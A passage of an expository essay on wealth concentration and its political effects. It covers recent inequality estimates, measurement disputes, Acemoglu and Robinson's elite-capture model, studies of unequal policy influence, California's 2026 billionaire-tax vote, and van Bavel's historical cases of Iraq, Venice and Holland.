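He also found that people move in and out of the top more than most models assume, which counts against the idea that a fixed set of dynasties is slowly accumulating the country's wealth. The top 1 per cent's share of wealth can rise for decades while the members of the group change. This turnover somewhat eases concern about individual families, but does much less to ease concern about entrenchment, because newcomers to the top have the same interest as their predecessors in protecting large fortunes.

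Hubmer, Krusell and Smith, by contrast, concluded that the main cause was less progressive taxation, not higher returns. Their account and Blanchet's may overlap, since lower taxes leave the rich with more to save and Blanchet was looking only for direct causes.

Existing taxes do little to slow the growth of the largest fortunes. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that effective income tax rates rise through most of the population, then fall sharply for people with more than $100 million. One reason is that much of their gain comes from shares that rise in value, and most countries tax such gains only when the owner sells. The Lab estimates that a 3 per cent global tax on this group's wealth would raise more than $750 billion a year. But their wealth has grown by about 8 per cent a year since the 1990s. If nothing else had changed, a 3 per cent tax would have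 cut that to just under 5 per cent, about as fast as the wealth of the poorer half of the world has grown.

A much higher tax would shrink these fortunes, which would in turn reduce the revenue from the tax. In Blanchet's main calculation, a tax on American wealth above $50 million would raise the most money at a rate of about 12 per cent. At that rate, it would eventually bring in only a quarter of what it would if fortunes stayed the same size. Some of the lost revenue would be due to avoidance, but most would be lost because the fortunes had shrunk, which is what a government trying to limit concentration wants. Blanchet also found that an annual wealth tax has a stronger effect than a seemingly comparable inheritance tax, particularly when people live long, because a fortune can compound for decades between one death and the next.

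### What recent figures show

The richest tenth of people own three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent, according to the World Inequality Lab. The sharpest change has been at the very top. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, held almost 4 per cent of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold more than 6 per cent today, so their share has grown by about 1.4 per cent a year. The World Inequality Lab warns that many countries, including some of the largest economies, don't publish reliable data on income and wealth.

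The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 dollar billionaires, 13 per cent more than a year before. Their combined wealth rose by nearly 25 per cent over the year to $19.7 trillion, more than double the $8.9 trillion of 2017. Bloomberg's *The World Now Has 3,302 Billionaires and They’re Getting Richer* dates the latest figures to April 2026 and reports that all personal wealth grew by 10.8 per cent in 2025.

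The 25 per cent rise in billionaires' total wealth partly reflects new billionaires, whose entire fortunes are added to the total once they pass $1 billion. The average fortune rose by only 10 per cent, from about $5.4 billion to just under $6 billion. Existing billionaires' fortunes probably grew faster than that, since newcomers tend to be near the bottom of the list and pull the average down.

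UBS classes 2,301 of the billionaires as self-made and says they hold more than two-thirds of the total wealth. The other 1,001 are multi-generational, and their number grew by 16 per cent, against 12 per cent for the self-made. The large number of self-made billionaires fits Blanchet's finding that many people at the top are newcomers. Much of their wealth has yet to pass to heirs for the first time, so it is too early to know how many of these fortunes will last.

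In the United States, the top 1 per cent of households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3 per cent, according to Federal Reserve data reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The top 1 per cent's share is the highest since the data series began in 1989. The wealth of the richest 0.1 per cent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 per cent has grown by 68 per cent, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

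Share prices account for much of the recent change in American wealth inequality. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) notes that inequality levelled off for several years around 2020, before three years of strong stock market gains pushed it up. A bear market could bring it down without changing who controls which companies. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1% (99.9th to 100th Wealth Percentiles)* (2026) shows that the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent slipped from $25.2 trillion to $25.1 trillion in early 2026.

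A record like this applies only within its own data series. Greenberg and Gao cite estimates that put the top 1 per cent's share at 35.5 per cent in 2013, which is higher than the Federal Reserve's record figure for 2026. The same estimates put the bottom half's share at 1.1 per cent, after the housing crash had wiped out much of what these households owned. Their share has probably recovered somewhat since, even as the top has gained.

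### The longer view

In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in Western countries has become much larger and much more evenly spread since the early 1900s. Around 1910, the richest 1 per cent owned more than half of all private wealth in several European countries. Today they own roughly a fifth to a quarter. Most of the fall came before 1980, and in much of Europe the share has changed fairly little since. In the United States, the share fell from a lower peak and then rose again.

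Waldenström attributes most of the fall in the rich's share of wealth to the growth of ordinary people's wealth, and gives wars and high taxes less weight than Piketty does. In 1910 most households owned almost nothing. As wages rose and banks began to lend to ordinary buyers, millions of families bought homes and built up pension savings. The rich generally didn't become poorer over the century, but their wealth became a smaller share of a much larger total.

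Waldenström's findings are compatible with those of the World Inequality Lab. A group of fewer than 60,000 people can increase its share of world wealth by half in thirty years while the top 1 per cent in Sweden or France holds a far smaller share of national wealth than it did in 1910. The long fall in that share shows that other forces can outweigh compounding and luck in a profit-based economy, even over several generations. It does not show that they will continue to do so, because a country can shift to mass home ownership only once.

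### Why estimates differ

No rich country has a complete list of who owns what, so researchers have to infer much of it, often from the income that people report on their tax returns. If bonds pay 3 per cent on average, someone who reports $30,000 in interest probably owns bonds worth $1 million. But if rich people hold bonds that pay 6 per cent, the true figure is $500,000. A researcher who ignores the higher returns on large fortunes will therefore overstate how much the rich own. Saez and Zucman later revised their American estimates to allow for such differences. Smith, Zidar and Zwick also allow for them, and find a similar rise for the top 1 per cent but a smaller one for the top 0.01 per cent.

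Economists disagree most sharply about how concentrated American income is. Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimate that the top 1 per cent received about 19 per cent of national income before tax in 2019, and that this share had risen steeply since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, using much of the same tax data, put the figure at about 14 per cent. They find that the top 1 per cent's share after taxes and government benefits has hardly changed since the early 1960s.

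Estimates of the top 1 per cent's share of income differ mainly in how they allocate income that doesn't appear on tax returns, which is roughly 40 per cent of the total. It includes evaded income, untaxed pension contributions and employers' spending on health insurance. Suppose national income is 100, tax returns cover 60 of it, and the top 1 per cent report 12 of those 60. With these same tax returns, the top 1 per cent's share of national income is 20 per cent if the missing 40 is distributed like the reported income, 16 per cent if they receive a tenth of it, and 12.4 per cent if it is divided equally among everybody.

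Piketty, Saez and Zucman assume that people hide business income roughly in proportion to what they report. Auten and Splinter use the tax authority's random audits, which imply that much more of the hidden income belongs to people outside the top 1 per cent. Random audits are better evidence than an assumption of proportionality, but they often miss offshore accounts and complicated partnerships, which the very rich use most. Auten and Splinter's figure for the top 1 per cent may well be too low as a result.

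The after-tax figures also depend on an assumption about who benefits from public spending. Auten and Splinter count part of the cost of schools, roads and the army as income that everybody receives equally, while their opponents allocate it mostly in proportion to other income. Both teams find that the top 1 per cent's share of income before tax has risen since 1980. Even if Auten and Splinter are right about income, wealth could have become more concentrated, because rising share prices add to wealth but don't count as national income.

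Most estimates of wealth leave out the right to a future state pension, which is the most valuable thing many older people have. When Catherine, Miller and Sarin added the value of American Social Security, they found that the richest Americans' share of wealth had changed little over three decades. Pension rights belong in a comparison of living standards because they protect people from poverty in old age. But the figures without pensions are a better guide to who has the means to influence a government, because people can't sell a pension right, leave it to their children or use it to buy a newspaper company.

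## How wealth becomes political power

A billionaire has one vote, like everybody else, and in every democracy people with little wealth greatly outnumber the rich. If votes alone decided policy, the majority could tax large fortunes whenever it liked. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain why it often doesn't, and to measure how far rich people's influence exceeds their share of the vote.

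### A contest between the few and the many

In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) built a model in which a small elite and a large number of citizens compete to set the economic rules. In their 2006 working paper, the elite are landowners, and the two groups compete over whether landowners may hold wages below the market level.

Each year, every landowner decides how much to spend on influence, such as lobbyists, bribes or hired gunmen. The citizens' power depends partly on chance, because nobody can predict how well millions of people will organise. In a democracy, citizens also get a fixed amount of extra power from having the vote and political parties to represent them. Whichever side has more power sets that year's wage rule and decides whether the country will be a democracy the next year.

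Citizens spend nothing on influence in this model. There are so many of them that one person's contribution would make no difference, so each leaves the spending to others. Landowners are few enough that one landowner's money can affect the result.

Suppose there are ten landowners, and winning is worth £20 million to each of them. Under a dictatorship they spend £600,000 each and win 60 per cent of the time. Each stops there because his last £100,000 raises the group's chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth £100,000 to him. That increase is worth £1 million to the ten together, so all of them would gain if everyone spent more, but each would rather the others paid.

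If only five people owned the same land, each would have about £40 million at stake and would keep spending past that point. The elite in the model therefore wins more often when it has fewer members. It also wins more often when the rule is worth more to it and when its members care more about the future. If this is right, the same total wealth gives its owners more political power when fewer people own it. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the result depends on their simplifying assumptions. Under different assumptions, a larger elite could be stronger because it has more contributors.

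### When democracy changes nothing

Now suppose the country becomes a democracy, and that it would take £4 million of spending to match the citizens' bonus. Winning is worth as much to the landowners as it was before, so they have the same reason to spend up to the point where another pound stops paying for itself. Each spends an extra £400,000, which brings the total from £6 million to £10 million, and they win 60 per cent of the time again. In general, each member of the elite spends an extra

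*η*/(*φM*),

where *η* is the citizens' bonus, *φ* is the power that one unit of spending buys, and *M* is the number of people in the elite.

Acemoglu and Robinson call this full offset "invariance". The country can switch between democracy and dictatorship, but the chance that workers get a market wage is the same under both. Landowners spend more under democracy to get the same result, so the extra money is wasted.

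A somewhat larger bonus makes the citizens worse off, because democracy then costs the landowners more, so they spend more to avoid it and win more often. But a very large bonus can make democracy permanent. In some years the citizens are so disorganised that the landowners would win without spending anything if there were no bonus. If the bonus is large enough to outweigh even that disorganisation, the first pound a landowner spends achieves nothing. If each landowner then expects the others to spend nothing, none of them spends, and democracy and market wages last permanently.

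A landowner who expects the others to spend heavily may still find it worthwhile to join them. Two countries with identical constitutions could therefore end up with a secure democracy in one and an endless contest in the other, depending on what their landowners expect.

### Switching and capture

Acemoglu and Robinson point out that landowners make up for all the power they lose under democracy only in the special case where influence is as easy to buy as in a dictatorship. If courts and a free press make bribery and violence less effective, landowners make up for only part of the loss. The same happens if they can't immediately reverse a democracy's economic rules.

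The country then switches between regimes, but each regime tends to continue. If the landowners win 60 per cent of the time in a dictatorship and 20 per cent of the time in a democracy, a dictatorship lasts two and a half years on average and a democracy lasts five. In the long run, the country is a democracy two-thirds of the time, and workers get market wages more often than they would under full offset.

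Captured democracy arises from a different assumption, that overthrowing an elected government takes more power than changing a wage law. The landowners are then often strong enough to get the law they want but too weak to stage a coup. Elections can continue for decades while the economic rules favour a wealthy minority.

In this version, the landowners get their preferred wage rule even more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship. They have more reason to spend in a democracy, because the money that might win them the wage law might also end democracy itself. Citizens still defend democracy because they value it for other reasons, such as personal freedom. This result depends on a technical assumption about how the citizens' power varies. Without it, the landowners may win no more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship.

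Changing the voting rules may achieve little if the elite can spend more in response. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest also limiting what money and threats can achieve, for example by protecting parties from capture, and reducing what the elite gains by winning. If a well-paying factory opens nearby, landowners can't push wages below what the factory offers, so control of the wage law is worth less to them.

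Acemoglu and Robinson use historical cases, such as the American South after slavery, to illustrate their model, not to test it. The model also leaves out much of modern politics. Its landowners all want the same thing, whereas rich people today disagree about trade, immigration and even taxes. Its citizens can't form a trade union that hires its own lobbyists. We would need data to find out whether rich people in today's democracies win as often as the model allows.

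### Whether rich Americans get their way

The best-known attempt to answer it is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. It did in 588 cases, about a third. For each question, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they treated as the economic elite. They also recorded which interest groups were for or against the change.

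They then estimated how strongly each group's wishes predicted policy, first separately and then with all three in the same calculation. Higher numbers mean a stronger link.

| Group | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elite | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Considered alone, average citizens' support for a policy seems to matter a good deal, but its effect almost disappears once the calculation includes the other two groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that they get what they want mostly when richer people want it too. Several journalists went further and called the United States an oligarchy.

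Bashir (2015) showed that Gilens and Page's method could easily have missed real influence. The two income groups' wishes were closely correlated, at 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, researchers can tell whose wishes count only from the few cases where the groups disagree.

Bashir created artificial data with the same correlations, but in which average citizens had a bit more than half as much influence as the elite. In more than a fifth of his trials, Gilens and Page's method still estimated the citizens' influence at essentially zero. He calculated that the published result would be about 40 per cent as likely if average citizens' true effect were 0.41 as if it were 0.03. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should therefore be about 71 per cent confident in the smaller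 one. This evidence favours Gilens and Page, but it is far too weak to establish that average citizens have no influence. Gilens has disputed Bashir's simulations.

The calculation also explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes. Bashir found that when he swapped the figures for average citizens and the elite, the model correctly predicted almost as many policy changes. Changes that at least 80 per cent of the elite wanted happened 52 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly low if the elite dominate American politics. The rate was 47 per cent for changes that at least 80 per cent of average citizens wanted.

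*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) counts the disagreements in the same data. Majorities of rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Deciding each dispute by coin toss would give one side or the other a lead at least that large more than 40 per cent of the time. Poor Americans did noticeably worse than either group.

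Wins are an imperfect measure of influence, because a group can win without having any. Bashir notes that when average citizens and the rich disagreed, average citizens more often opposed change. Since about two-thirds of all proposals failed, average citizens would have won many times even without influence. The near-tie therefore probably understates the influence of the rich somewhat, though it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that average citizens always lose.

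These results provide little evidence about billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile usually has one or two good salaries, and its views on taxing a fortune of $10 billion may be close to those of the average voter. National surveys include too few very rich people to estimate their wishes this way.

The result for interest groups is firmer. Their estimated influence hardly changes when the calculation includes everybody else's wishes, so the overlap that Bashir identified doesn't affect it. Gilens and Page point out that most lobbyists and interest groups represent businesses or professionals, and few represent the poor or the economic interests of ordinary workers. Wealth may therefore influence policy more through organised business than through the opinions of well-off individuals. However, lobbyists may pick causes they expect to win, which would make them look more powerful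 than they are.

### The same question in Europe

Studies of Europe suggest that unequal influence is not much smaller in countries where parties rely less on private money, so campaign donations are probably not its main source. Wouter Schakel (2021) examined nearly 300 policy proposals in the Netherlands and found that policy followed the wishes of people with high incomes much more closely than those of people with low or middle incomes. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer found that policy in Germany was linked to the opinions of the better-off but not to those of the poor.

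These studies face the same difficulty as Gilens and Page's, since rich and poor Europeans also agree on most questions. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2024) compared many countries and found a small advantage for the rich. Because the two groups agree so often, policy can match their wishes at similar rates on average even if their influence differs greatly.

The Dutch and German results make it less likely that donations explain everything. Richer people vote more, and most members of parliament have university degrees and above-average incomes, so they may share the views of the better-off even without donations. Governments also depend on private firms to invest. A strict limit on campaign spending would not remove these influences.

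### What the very rich spend on campaigns

American law puts few limits on political spending by individuals. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and a related ruling in 2010, a rich person has been able to give unlimited sums to groups that campaign for or against a candidate, as long as the groups don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Donald Trump.

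Heavy spending often fails to win elections. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only in American Samoa. In 2025, Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by about 10 percentage points. Winners usually outspend losers, but donors also like to back likely winners, so the spending gap doesn't measure how many votes the money won.

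Ballot measures are closer to the contest in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because voters decide directly on a rule. In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents with more than $1 billion. It would have covered most kinds of wealth, including ownership of companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). A union of healthcare workers backed the tax, mainly to replace an estimated $100 billion in federal health funding that the state will lose over five years.

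Opponents of Prop 40, a proposed California tax on billionaires' wealth, outspent the union's side by more than ten to one, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). One opposition committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, ABC News reported in *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). CBS News reported that the campaign broke the state's spending records for a tax measure.

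A billionaire had a clear financial reason to spend so much. Someone with $200 billion would have owed $10 billion under the tax, so a $100 million donation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point. If the tax had raised $100 billion, each Californian would have gained about $2,500, so an individual supporter had little reason to donate even that much. The union partly solved this problem by organising its members, but it still had far less money than its opponents.

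California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax on billionaires. "No" had 52.8 per cent of the vote when the Associated Press called the result on 9 November, according to the Daily Bruin's *Californians reject Prop 40, preventing one-time billionaire tax* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich — Sometimes* (2026) describes the same voters' more mixed verdict on taxes as a whole.

| Measure | What it would do | Result |
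|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3 | Make a tax on high incomes permanent | Approved |
| Proposition 40 | Tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5 per cent | Rejected |
| Proposition 41 | Make taxation more transparent | Rejected |
| Proposition 42 | Ban wealth taxes and retroactive taxes | Approved |
| Proposition 43 | Make it harder for local governments to raise taxes | Rejected |

### What the money bought in California

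The vote was close enough for money to have decided it. The tax would have passed if about 3 in every 100 voters had switched from "no" to "yes". In polls, support fell 6 points over the last two months of the campaign, turning a narrow lead into a defeat. A campaign that cost well over $300 million could plausibly have caused half of that fall.

But the opponents had political support as well as money. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the state's largest teachers' union all opposed the tax, although the state Democratic Party supported it. Some of them worried that billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax, on which California's budget relies heavily. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had already begun cutting ties with the state. Nearly all the revenue would have gone to healthcare, which gave supporters of other public services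 a reason to fear the tax. The political scientist Thad Kousser called this design "an unforced error".

Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of a long Californian habit of rejecting or limiting taxes at the ballot box. That habit only partly explains the result, since the same voters made the high-income tax permanent. Comparing the two taxes doesn't cleanly test the influence of money either, because the high-income measure continued a familiar tax, while the other was the first of its kind in the country and had far more determined opponents.

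Opinion on the billionaire tax divided less by income than by age. About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, and roughly 6 in 10 of those with higher incomes opposed it, according to ABC News. Most voters under 30 supported it, and about 7 in 10 of those aged 65 or over opposed it. Billionaires needed and got the votes of millions of people who would never have paid the tax.

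Billionaires put Propositions 41 and 42 on the ballot to block the wealth tax, so the results help show what money can do. Proposition 41 failed, and Proposition 42 passed with 51.3 per cent of the vote. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing their own. Proposition 42 is partly an exception because it created a new rule, although the rule was meant to prevent change.

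The ban may also matter longer than the defeat of Proposition 40. The union plans to try again in 2028, but any new wealth tax will now have to overcome the ban as well. Temporary spending can have lasting effects in this way, which is closer to entrenchment than a single lost vote is.

### People, taxes or the system

There is little evidence that particular people are entrenched. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the same landowners remain in place forever, but Blanchet found considerable turnover among the richest Americans. Brin and Page had no fortune to protect thirty years ago, yet they have since acted as people from long-wealthy families would have.

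There is a better case that low taxes on large fortunes are becoming entrenched, because the people who would pay higher taxes have a lot at stake, are few enough to organise, and can threaten to leave. Still, voters kept the tax on high incomes, and the ban on wealth taxes passed so narrowly that a small change in opinion could reverse it. The ban and the one expensive defeat are therefore at most early signs of entrenchment.

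Hardly any of this evidence concerns the profit-based economy. Proposition 40 would have left private investors in control of California's companies. Mark Zuckerberg had made an arrangement with Meta to help him pay the tax without giving up his stake. Finland's example suggests that a country could reverse every tax victory the rich have won without changing its economic system.

Surveys like those Gilens and Page used can't fill this gap, because they mostly cover proposals that politicians are already discussing. Few American politicians propose ending private ownership of most firms. That could be because wealthy people have kept the idea off the agenda, or because most voters don't want it.

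Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests that owners would fight much harder over ownership than over a tax. Taking over a company without compensation would cost its owners twenty times as much as a 5 per cent tax on their shares. The owners would probably also have more allies, since millions of people have pension savings in shares. But a plan that paid owners a fair price, or transferred shares slowly, would give them much less to lose and might meet much weaker resistance.

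## Market economies that rose and declined before 1800

In *The Invisible Hand?* (2016), the Dutch economic historian Bas van Bavel argues that the rich usually end up rewriting the rules of a market economy in their own favour, and that this eventually ruins the economy. He draws mainly on three places that were among the richest in the world before 1800: Iraq, northern Italy and the Low Countries (roughly today's Netherlands and Belgium).

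### The cycle

Van Bavel studies factor markets, the markets in land, labour and capital rather than finished goods. Many societies have had a market in bread while custom, family or a lord decided who farmed which field. Where factor markets dominate, a farmer leases her field at a negotiated rent, hires labourers for wages and borrows money to buy seed.

He thinks these markets emerge in societies that are already fairly free and prosperous, after revolts have left no single group in control. Trade in land and labour then makes the economy richer, because fields go to people who can use them well and workers move to where they earn more. But landowners and lenders can use their income to buy more land and make more loans, and after several generations a few families own much of the wealth. They use it to gain political power, much as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and use that power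 to shape the markets to their advantage. Eventually they earn more from land, government debt and public office than from new mills or ships, so they invest less in production and growth stops.

Van Bavel never sets this chain out step by step, so Vries (2017), in *Inevitable decline?*, had to piece much of it together from the case studies. Any step could fail to lead to the next, since owners can grow richer without gaining power, or gain power without harming growth. Van Bavel nevertheless calls the outcome almost inevitable. He argues that by the time the damage is obvious, the people who could reform the system are the ones who benefit from it.

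### Iraq, about 500 to 1100

In a favourable review of van Bavel's book, Rubin (2018) writes that Baghdad in 800 had more inhabitants than the thirteen largest Christian cities of Western Europe combined. Van Bavel dates the growth of Iraq's factor markets to the centuries before about 750, and the concentration of ownership to the two centuries after. He puts Iraq's Gini coefficient of wealth in the tenth century at 0.99.

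Iraq's estimated Gini of 0.99 would result if 1 per cent of the people shared all the wealth equally and everybody else owned nothing. Van Bavel reports in *Looking for the islands of equality in a sea of inequality* (2020) that the figure in pre-industrial Europe was usually between 0.6 and 0.9. The Iraqi estimate is uncertain because few records survive of what ordinary Iraqis owned. If the other 99 per cent had a tenth of the wealth, in tools, animals and household goods, the Gini would be 0.89, within the European range. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that some Iraqis were immensely rich, but it does not reliably show that Iraq was far more unequal than Europe.

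The timing of the decline is also uncertain. *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq from the Arab Conquest* (Campopiano 2012) describes a large fall in Iraq's tax revenue between the seventh century and 945. That could mean that farms produced less, or only that powerful landowners paid less. *Economic Performance and Economic Growth in the Early Islamic World* (Shatzmiller 2011) finds that from about 750 to about 1100 the economy grew across the Caliphate, the Islamic empire ruled from Baghdad for much of this period. Both findings can be true if other provinces grew while Iraq shrank, but they are still consistent with a wide range of dates for the decline.

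Rubin notes that Iraq had begun to fall behind well before the Mongols destroyed what was left of the Caliphate in 1258, which weakens the traditional explanation that invasion caused its fall. Internal wars are harder to rule out as a cause. Enslaved labourers in southern Iraq fought the government from 869 to 883, and their revolt did enormous damage. Van Bavel could fairly answer that large landowners had brought the slaves there.

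*Factor markets in early Islamic Iraq, c. 600-1100 AD* (van Bavel, Campopiano and Dijkman, 2014) is more cautious than van Bavel's later book. It presents as a hypothesis the idea that markets led to inequality, which then led to the markets' decline. The surviving evidence does not seem strong enough to establish it.

### How Venice let poor merchants rise

Northern Italy, van Bavel's second case, has much better records. Venice is the clearest example of rich people closing a market. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) traced Venetian families through eight centuries of contracts, council lists and marriages.

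Venice's ruler, the doge, was close to a hereditary monarch until 1032, when merchants enriched by overseas trade forced Venice to hold proper elections for the office. After a mob killed a doge in 1172, leading families set up a parliament called the Great Council. Within about twenty years, the doge could do almost nothing without the council's approval.

Merchants also developed a contract, the *colleganza*, that let people without money take part in long-distance trade. In its simplest form, an investor in Venice supplied all the capital for a single voyage, and a travelling merchant did the trading. The investor took three-quarters of any profit and bore any loss, so the merchant owed nothing if the ship sank. In August 1199 Giovanni Agadi entrusted 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Zaccaria Stagnario, who was sailing for Constantinople. If the voyage doubled the money, as successful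 voyages commonly did, Agadi would gain 225 pounds and Stagnario 75.

Stagnario was the grandson of a freed Croatian slave. By 1207 he held public office in Constantinople and was rich enough to finance other people's voyages, including some to a slave-trading port on the Black Sea.

New wealth led to political office. Puga and Trefler compared Venice's Great Council of the early 1260s with that of the mid-1290s. Of the 162 families in the earlier council, 47 had no seats in the later one, where 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. Some of the grandest families also lost ground. The Falier, who had produced two doges, fell from sixth to seventeenth place by number of seats.

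### How the rich closed the council, then the trade

The old families tried to stop this. Four motions to restrict membership of the Great Council failed between 1286 and 1296, but one passed in February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years could return with the support of 12 members of a 40-man committee that the old families controlled. Newcomers faced much higher barriers. Under further laws, by 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members. Historians call these changes the *Serrata*, or closure.

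Opponents tried to storm the Great Council in 1300 and attempted an armed uprising in 1310. Both failed partly through luck. The council's leaders responded by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon had its own police. They also admitted potential enemies to the Great Council to win them over. Its membership grew from about 415 to about 950, and of the 257 families in it in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure.

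Puga and Trefler use a simple model of revolt to explain why the council expanded before it restricted trade. The rich needed more allies to restrict trade than to close the council, because restricting trade angered more people. Suppose each member of the ruling group is worth three outsiders in a fight, because the group controls the state's forces. Closing the council angers only the middling merchants who hoped to join it. If they are 25 per cent of the population, a ruling group of 9 per cent can defeat them. Restricting trade angers nearly everyone outside the ruling group, so the group must exceed 25 per cent of the population to be safe. Venice's real nobility was much smaller than that, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

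The restrictions on trade came within a decade of the last council law. A law of 1324 forbade merchants from shipping goods worth more than their wealth as assessed for tax, which shut out people too poor to be taxed. The state also took over the fast, well-armed galleys that carried silk, spices and bullion, and held auctions, open only to nobles, for the right to run each voyage.

Puga and Trefler searched 2,833 commercial documents for surviving *colleganza* contracts. They counted merchants as commoners if their families had no seat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

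| Period | Surviving contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42 per cent |
| 1201–1220 | 63 | 38 per cent |
| 1221–1240 | 79 | 53 per cent |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51 per cent |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27 per cent |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3 per cent |

The drop after 1323 is less certain than it looks, because a single notary drew up all 34 of the later contracts. Commoners took part in 7 of the 44 contracts he drew up from 1317 to 1323. If nothing had changed in 1324, a fall at least as large as the one in his contracts would have occurred by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The state also enforced the 1324 law only on and off, and had other reasons for it, such as preventing tax evasion. The rule on galleys is firmer evidence, since it explicitly excluded commoners and lasted.

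Control of the galleys then narrowed further among the nobles. A galley's cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, and rich families raised such sums among brothers and in-laws instead of through contracts with strangers. By 1500 three brothers of the Marcello family held every share in two of the three galleys on one route. In 1506 their relative Michiel da Lezze told his son to agree with the other operators to push the price of wool down in Valencia, then up in Venice. Twelve families provided half of all galley investment between 1495 and 1529.

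All twelve were also among the best connected by marriage, and nearly all the families at the centre of the marriage network in the 1400s had held many seats before the closure. Puga and Trefler use marriages as a stand-in for wealth because Venice has no series of wealth records. The stand-in is fairly good, since families' positions in the network closely match their ranking in a tax assessment of 1379. But the system protected noble rank better than noble fortunes. Many nobles became poor, and in 1367 the poorer nobles used their votes in the council to win a fairer share of government jobs.

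### What happened to Venice and its neighbours afterwards

Venice fits the first half of van Bavel's cycle very well, since open trade created rich families who then closed both politics and trade to others. But it fits the second half badly. Venice struggled in the mid-1300s, but it also faced the plague of 1348 and repeated wars with Genoa. Trade recovered after 1380, and in the 1400s the city began a long expansion into woollen cloth, glass, printing and other industries. By the mid-1500s industry mattered more to its economy than maritime trade. Puga and Trefler think the closure pushed people out of shipping and into manufacturing. The closure may well have made Venice less prosperous than it could have been, but the city remained rich for more than two centuries afterwards.

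Elsewhere in northern and central Italy, wealthy townspeople bought up much of the surrounding countryside. The Gini coefficient for property in the city of Florence was about 0.79 in 1427, according to a tax survey that is among the best records of medieval wealth. If van Bavel is right, the art such people paid for was a symptom of decline, because they were spending money on prestige that they could have invested in production. But the Black Death had killed a third or more of the population, which shrank the economy and raised wages for generations. The effects of concentrated ownership are very hard to separate from those of the plague.

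### The Low Countries, about 1100 to 1800

Holland, the third case, is the one van Bavel knows best and the one for which his critics have the best figures. He dates the start of its decline to the first decades of the seventeenth century, when Amsterdam was becoming the leading port in the world. Vries objects that Holland's total output kept growing in the eighteenth century, especially in the second half, according to estimates by Jan Luiten van Zanden and Bas van Leeuwen. The stock of buildings, ships and equipment per person also rose after 1720. By van Bavel's own account, wages in Holland held steady during the seventeenth century while falling in other parts of Western Europe, but did not rise above their late medieval level.

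The inequality figures don't show a clear turning point either. Estimates based on house rents put Holland's income Gini at roughly 0.56 in 1561 and a little over 0.6 in 1732, so incomes were already very unequal before the great boom began.

Van Bavel attributes much of Holland's decline to rich Hollanders who moved their money into government debt, foreign investments and public office. Hodgson (2020) replies in *On the limits of markets* that this argument confuses finance with capital goods, the ships, looms and buildings that people use to produce things. When a merchant pays 1,000 guilders for an existing bond, the seller receives 1,000 guilders and can spend it on a ship. The purchase itself uses up none of the timber or labor needed to build one. A boom in bond trading is therefore not evidence of falling investment. To measure investment, a historian has to count capital goods such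 as ships and looms.

Newly issued bonds are different, because the government spends the money. The Dutch government spent much of it on war, which van Bavel considers unproductive. Vries doubts that the economy would have done better if the rich had refused to lend, since the country had aggressive neighbours and losing a war would also have been expensive. He also thinks van Bavel plays down the import restrictions those neighbours used to shut out Dutch goods.

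Van Bavel's reply, *Market dominance and endogenous decline* (2020), calls Hodgson's review lucid but incomplete. It restates his view that wealth turns into political power in all market economies, in a loop that is very hard to break. That view doesn't depend on how he uses the word "capital", so Hodgson's criticism doesn't undermine it. His claim that finance drained money out of production is more vulnerable.

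### Whether the elite caused the decline

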